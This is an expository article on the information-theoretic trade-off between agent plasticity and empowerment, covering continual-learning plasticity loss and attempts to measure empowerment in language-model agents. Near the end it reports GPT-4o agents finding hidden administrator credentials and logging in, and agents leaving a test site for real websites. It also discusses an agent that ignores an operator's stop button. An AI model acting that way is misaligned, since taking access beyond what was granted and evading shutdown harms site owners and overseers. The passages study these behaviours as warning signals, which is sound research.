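A later paper, *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), treats the limit as a budget for an interface that must carry evidence to the agent and the agent's influence to the world. In one of its examples, an agent that seeks only empowerment chooses a distractor that it can set to any state, and so learns nothing about the question it could have investigated.

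### How far the limit reaches

The theorem limits the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment, and most agents may be far below that limit. With 16 actions and at least as many observations, the limit over 1,000 rounds is 4,000 bits. An agent whose plasticity and empowerment add up to 100 bits can still increase both. It has to give up some of one to gain more of the other only when the sum is near the limit. According to Hadi, Abel stressed this in his talk, calling the result a dilemma and not a trade-off that applies everywhere.

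The first version of the paper states the result less carefully. It describes the achievable levels of empowerment as "strictly determined" by the agent's plasticity, and suggests that the trade-off is always present to some extent. The proof shows only that plasticity caps empowerment. Abel and colleagues write empowerment as m minus plasticity minus a gap, and the theorem does not rule out a gap nearly as large as m.

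The theorem also does not prevent an agent from having the most empowerment and the most plasticity that its particular environment allows. In the second row of the two-round game, the environment flips a coin for O1 and returns A1 as O2. Because O1 is pure chance, no agent can have more than 1 bit of empowerment there. Plasticity is also limited to 1 bit, and the agent in that row has 1 bit of each. But no agent can have the 2 bits of empowerment possible in the first environment and any plasticity at the same time.

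The limit also applies only when we measure both flows over the same pair of windows. Suppose an agent flips a coin in round 1 and the environment returns the result as the observation. In round 2 the environment flips a coin, and in round 3 the agent copies the result. Empowerment from the round 1 action to the round 1 observation is 1 bit, the most that one binary symbol can carry. Plasticity from the round 2 observation to the round 3 action is also 1 bit. Abel and colleagues conclude that agents may alternate between phases of high empowerment and high plasticity.

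Effective exploration may require an agent to have empowerment first, to bring about varied outcomes, and then plasticity, to respond to what it has learned. Hadi reports that Abel described it this way when the psychologist Alison Gopnik asked how the result relates to the balance between exploring and exploiting.

Alternating doesn't get around the limit for the exchange as a whole. Over all three rounds of the example, the bound is 3 bits, and the agent has used 2 of them. There is also no trade-off between plasticity and empowerment when every observation came before every action, as when we ask how yesterday's events affected today's behaviour, because empowerment over those two windows is zero whatever the agent does.

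Finally, the theorem limits actual empowerment and plasticity, not their potential values. In the two-round game, the echoing environment has 2 bits of potential empowerment, because a coin-flipping agent could obtain that much. The agent that flips a coin for A1 and then copies O1 has 1 bit of potential plasticity, because it would reach that much in an environment with a random O1. These potentials add up to 3 bits, which is more than the bound of 2. When this agent is in the echoing environment, however, O1 repeats A1, A2 repeats O1, and O2 repeats A2, so its actual empowerment is 1 bit, from the first coin flip, and its actual plasticity is 0.

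## What does the result mean for continual learning and agent design?

Continual learning is the study of systems that keep learning while their data change. Researchers in this field call a neural network plastic if it can still learn something new, and they test this by measuring how well or how quickly it learns a new task. Abel and colleagues cite this work but measure a different quantity, the number of bits flowing from observations to actions.

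### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, paired up 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs to make a long series of two-way sorting tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network went through 1,200 small training images 250 times and then sorted 200 new ones. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. Forgetting can't explain the fall, because each test covers only the task the network has just learned. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did only slightly better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and at some settings they did worse.

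A simulated ant-like robot had the same trouble even on a floor that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this damage with continual backpropagation, which resets a few of the network's least-used units to fresh random values during training. In one experiment, it reset about one unit every 200 updates.

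Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models for plasticity loss in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how fast its errors fell. Training on the other languages helped most of the models at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. Each doubling of model size delayed the start of this decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating from this trend, they expect a model with a billion parameters to start declining after 1.8 trillion tokens, or word pieces. The three smallest models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

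These effects were small, at most a few per cent for the larger models, and the models were tiny by current standards. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) reports only limited loss when a language model was fine-tuned on one task after another, though that experiment was designed to isolate a mechanism, not to simulate long-term use. The cause remains unsettled. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found growing weights and inactive units in many of their models, but neither tracked the decline in all of them. Prakash, He and colleagues find in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails on a new task, the error surface becomes flat in most directions, which leaves gradient descent little slope to follow.

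### Responding without learning

Measuring plasticity in bits could miss this decline entirely. If a deterministic network sorts images drawn at random from two equally common classes and gives each answer half the time, its plasticity is 1 bit per image, because nobody could predict the answer without seeing the image. Its plasticity is the same whether 88% of its answers are right or 50%.

Choosing windows that measure the flow from the training examples to the later answers can also fail to isolate learning. Suppose each picture shows a circle or a square with equal probability, and a hidden coin flip decides which shape has the label 1. The agent sees one labelled picture, then has to name the label of a new one. A learner works out the rule from the first picture and is always right. A second agent always answers 1 for a square and is right half the time.

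| Flow | Learner | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled picture → answer | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| New picture → answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both pictures → answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Labelled picture → policy | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first row is zero even for the learner, because an agent that knows the rule still can't guess the answer without seeing the new picture. The two agents differ only in the last row, which shows whether the labelled picture changed the rule the agent then applied.

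Abel and colleagues propose this kind of variant. In one version, an agent holds one policy at a time from a finite set, and they measure the directed information from its observations to its sequence of policies. Another version measures the directed information from observations to the agent's internal state, such as its memory or parameters. They expect the mathematics to carry over largely unchanged.

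Both versions depend on how we describe the agent. The learner above can also be described as a single fixed function of everything it has seen. If the set of policies includes that function, the learner's policy never changes and its plasticity is zero. Conversely, the state version gives a high score to an agent that merely stores its latest observation. In the ant experiment, the network's weights kept growing while the network lost its ability to learn, so a large flow of information into the weights doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is learning anything useful.

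The theory also doesn't yet define stability, which in continual learning means keeping up performance on earlier tasks. Abel and colleagues think their definition of plasticity could support a clean account of the stability–plasticity dilemma, but they leave that account out of scope. Lucas and Precup write that the framework has already successfully recast the dilemma as one between empowerment and plasticity. That seems premature, because an agent can have empowerment without retaining anything. For example, an agent that flips coins in a world that repeats each flip back to it has the most empowerment possible and remembers nothing. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adopts the plasticity measure but describes it more modestly as "environment pressure on the agent", which fits reflexes as well as learning.

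### Changing the world from outside or inside

In continual-learning experiments, researchers usually shuffle the labels, alter the inputs or switch the agent to another Atari game. Abel and colleagues suggest treating each change as a separate environment. But as with the two button machines, if the environments are deterministic, the agent's plasticity is 0, however differently it behaves in each.

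The measure registers such a shift only if the shift is random within one environment. Suppose an environment is deterministic except for its labelling rule, which is drawn uniformly at random from eight rules at the start. A deterministic agent that discovers the rule and behaves differently under each one has a plasticity of 3 bits, because its actions eventually reveal the rule, which it could only have learned from its observations. The ImageNet experiment has this form, since each run used a different sequence of tasks.

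The score can also mislead when a set mixes deterministic and noisy environments. If a set holds several deterministic environments and one of pure coin flips, an agent that copies each flip gets a high score for the whole set, however badly it does in the others. For continual learning, it would be more useful to know the agent's average or worst response to a shift.

### Two levers

In the March 2026 talk that Hadi wrote up, Abel showed two small experiments with a two-armed bandit, a test problem in which an agent chooses between two levers that each pay out with a fixed, unknown probability. The agent estimates what each lever pays and usually pulls the one with the higher estimate, but with probability ε it picks one at random. Plasticity fell as ε rose and reached zero at ε = 1, where the payouts no longer affect what the agent does.

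The second experiment varied the agent's starting estimates. Agents with low estimates tended to stick to one lever, since its first payout made it look better than the other. Agents with high estimates tried both levers, because whichever one they tried paid less than estimated and the other then looked better. These optimistic agents had higher empowerment.

Hadi gives no figures, but the two extremes are easy to calculate. If the levers pay out 90% and 10% of the time, an agent that pulls at random has 0.531 bits of empowerment per pull. An agent that has permanently settled on the better lever collects the most money, but it has no empowerment, because its choice never varies, and no plasticity, because it has finished learning. The networks in the ImageNet experiment still had plenty to learn but couldn't learn it. A drop in plasticity, measured in bits, would look the same in both cases.

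Alison Gopnik found it counterintuitive that more exploration should mean less plasticity, so she asked about the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Abel thought this trade-off was related to the one between plasticity and empowerment, but distinct from it. An agent that pulls levers at random has the empowerment that good exploration needs but not the plasticity, because it changes the world but learns nothing from the result.

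Gopnik also applied the idea to development, saying that in many species young animals have high plasticity and little empowerment, and adults the reverse. Young brains grow many synapses and later prune them, while adult brains are fast and efficient but change less easily. She added that some animals, such as chickens, may develop the opposite way. She also said that children seem to seek gains in empowerment more than empowerment itself, since they get bored with a toy once they have mastered it.

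This idea is attractive, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which shows only that an agent can't have maximal plasticity and maximal empowerment at once, not which should come first. It is also unclear which kind of empowerment Gopnik means. An adult with a practised skill may act very predictably, and so have little actual empowerment. Her reading makes more sense for potential empowerment, the range of things an adult could do, which the theorem doesn't limit.

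Gopnik then suggested that a base language model, before fine-tuning, is highly plastic because its output depends so heavily on its input, but has little empowerment because its output changes nothing about the model. Abel tentatively agreed about the plasticity but was less sure about the empowerment, since language models can strongly influence the people who talk to them. He also pointed out that the answer depends on the time period. A model may be very plastic within one conversation, but its plasticity would be zero over weeks or months without updates to its weights.

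That zero holds only if the windows fall in separate conversations. A model with frozen weights and no stored notes scores 0 when we compare last week's messages with this week's replies. If both windows cover the whole month, the total includes the effect of messages on replies within every conversation that month, so it is large.

### An agent that seeks plasticity

Lucas and Precup asked what an agent would do if plasticity were its only aim. They adapted the Bellman equation, the standard tool for planning in reinforcement learning, which sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. In their version the reward is information:

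V(s, a) = the maximum, over response rules π, of the average of log₂[π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)] + γV(s′, a′).

Here s and a are the last state and action, s′ is the new state and a′ is the agent's next action. π is the probability of a′ after the agent sees s′, and q is its probability for someone who hasn't seen s′. The discount γ was 0.9 in the experiments. If two next states are equally likely and the agent takes a different action in each, then π is 1, q is ½ and the reward is 1 bit. If it takes the same action in both, the reward is 0.

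A computer can solve the equation by starting with every value at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Lucas and Precup prove that each pass shrinks the gap between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size, so the process converges to a single answer.

Some deterministic rule is always among the best. Suppose a fair coin decides the next state and the agent copies it with some rate of error. The flow is 1 bit with no errors, 0.531 bits with one error in ten, 0 when half the copies are wrong, and 1 bit again when all of them are. Any mixture of always copying correctly and always copying wrongly gives less than 1 bit. In general, mutual information is convex in the response rule, so a mixture of rules never beats the best rule in it. Adding the future values doesn't change this, because they enter as a plain average. The paper's proof treats q as a constant, although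 q changes whenever π does, but the result still holds.

This cuts the search down to a finite number of rules. The agent has to choose its responses to all possible next states together, because each choice affects q. With four actions and ten possible next states, there are over a million combinations, so Lucas and Precup use a method that discards inferior ones early.

In the two-state world described earlier, the agent can control its next state only when it is in state 1. There, action 0 moves it to state 0 and action 1 keeps it in state 1. The most plastic agent always plays action 0 in state 1, giving up control to return to state 0, where its actions make no difference and it can't predict the next state.

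Lucas and Precup report a plasticity of 0.92 bits for this agent, which is too high to be a long-run rate of directed information. The agent never plays action 0 twice in a row, because that action takes it to state 0, where it plays action 1. A sequence of two symbols with this restriction carries at most 0.694 bits per step, whatever the odds of leaving state 0. If those odds are even, the agent spends two thirds of its time in state 0, and the entropy of a single action is 0.918 bits, which rounds to the reported figure. The true rate would then be two thirds of a bit, so the reported figure probably doesn't account for how well earlier actions predict the next one.

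They do acknowledge that their equation doesn't fully match directed information, since they found several rules with the same value under the equation but different amounts of plasticity. One reason is that the equation counts only the response to the newest state. Suppose the states are coin flips and the agent always copies the flip before last. Directed information is 1 bit per step, but the equation's value is zero because the previous state already determines the action.

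An agent whose only objective is plasticity seeks out noise. In the two-room grid, it chose the random room, where there is nothing to learn and its responses achieve nothing. In a second test, wind pushed the agent at random across a five-lane road. The agent placed the lowest value on trying to drive off the edge because the wind had fewer places to push it there. This resembles sensible driving, but nothing in the equation rewards safety.

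### Advice for designers

Abel and colleagues call it "prudent" to design agents with both plasticity and empowerment in mind, since pushing one too far can reduce the other. Lucas and Precup describe this as a theory that robust agents must keep both above critical thresholds, but Abel and colleagues name no thresholds and don't show that any exist.

They also hope for new results connecting this balance to the design of safe agents, because an agent needs enough plasticity to adapt and enough empowerment to influence its environment. This is speculation, and they prove nothing about safety. One difficulty is that the measure treats all observations alike. Suppose an operator presses a stop button at random in one step out of a thousand. An agent that always obeys gains only about 0.011 bits of plasticity per step from obeying. A redesign that made it ignore the button would barely change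 its total plasticity, and the agent could make up the loss by reacting slightly more to noise. A safety engineer would need to separately measure the information flow from the button to the agent's actions.

The framework also doesn't account for an agent's purposes. Abel suggested at the talk that one could treat reward as a special part of the observation and measure how sensitive an agent is to changes in it, but he conceded that this wouldn't show whether the agent's influence serves a goal. Hadi's main objection was that the framework has no place for a world model, the internal picture an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. He speculated that an agent with a perfect model might have maximal empowerment and no plasticity, because it would have nothing left to update. That would be true if plasticity were defined by learning. Under the behavioural definition, a poker player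 who knows the odds perfectly still has plasticity, because the cards they see affect how they play.

A designer following this advice would first have to measure plasticity and empowerment, which is hard outside toy problems. Even with two actions and two observations, there are over a million possible histories after ten rounds. Abel and colleagues suggest adapting existing estimators of directed information to the GDI.

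*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) makes practical progress on empowerment by estimating how much an agent's current action reveals about a later state, given the present one. The estimate is computed for the agent as it actually behaves, though it measures single actions rather than whole windows. The method turns text into lists of numbers and trains a network to distinguish the state that really followed from states taken from other runs. The network does this once with the action and once without it, and the difference between its scores gives the estimate. In small games where the true values could be calculated, their rank correlation with the estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94.

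They then compared the estimates with performance on realistic tasks. On three of four test websites, agents with more empowerment also earned more reward. The exception was a copy of Reddit, where one model had a high empowerment estimate partly because 40% of its runs left the copy for real outside websites. In a customer-service test where every model failed nearly all the tasks, the weakest models had the highest estimates because they invented invalid commands and received many different error messages.

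Song and colleagues also tested the measure as a warning signal. They hid the login details for a shop's administration page on another page, and GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects approximation error. The method picked out a moment when an agent gained access, even though nobody had programmed it to look for logins.

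Because plasticity mirrors empowerment, the same approach should work for plasticity with actions and observations exchanged. It would probably have the same weakness, and give a high score to a model that responds to each error message with a different useless command. Lucas and Precup's own method requires the exact probabilities of the world it plans in, and they call a version that learns from samples the natural next step.
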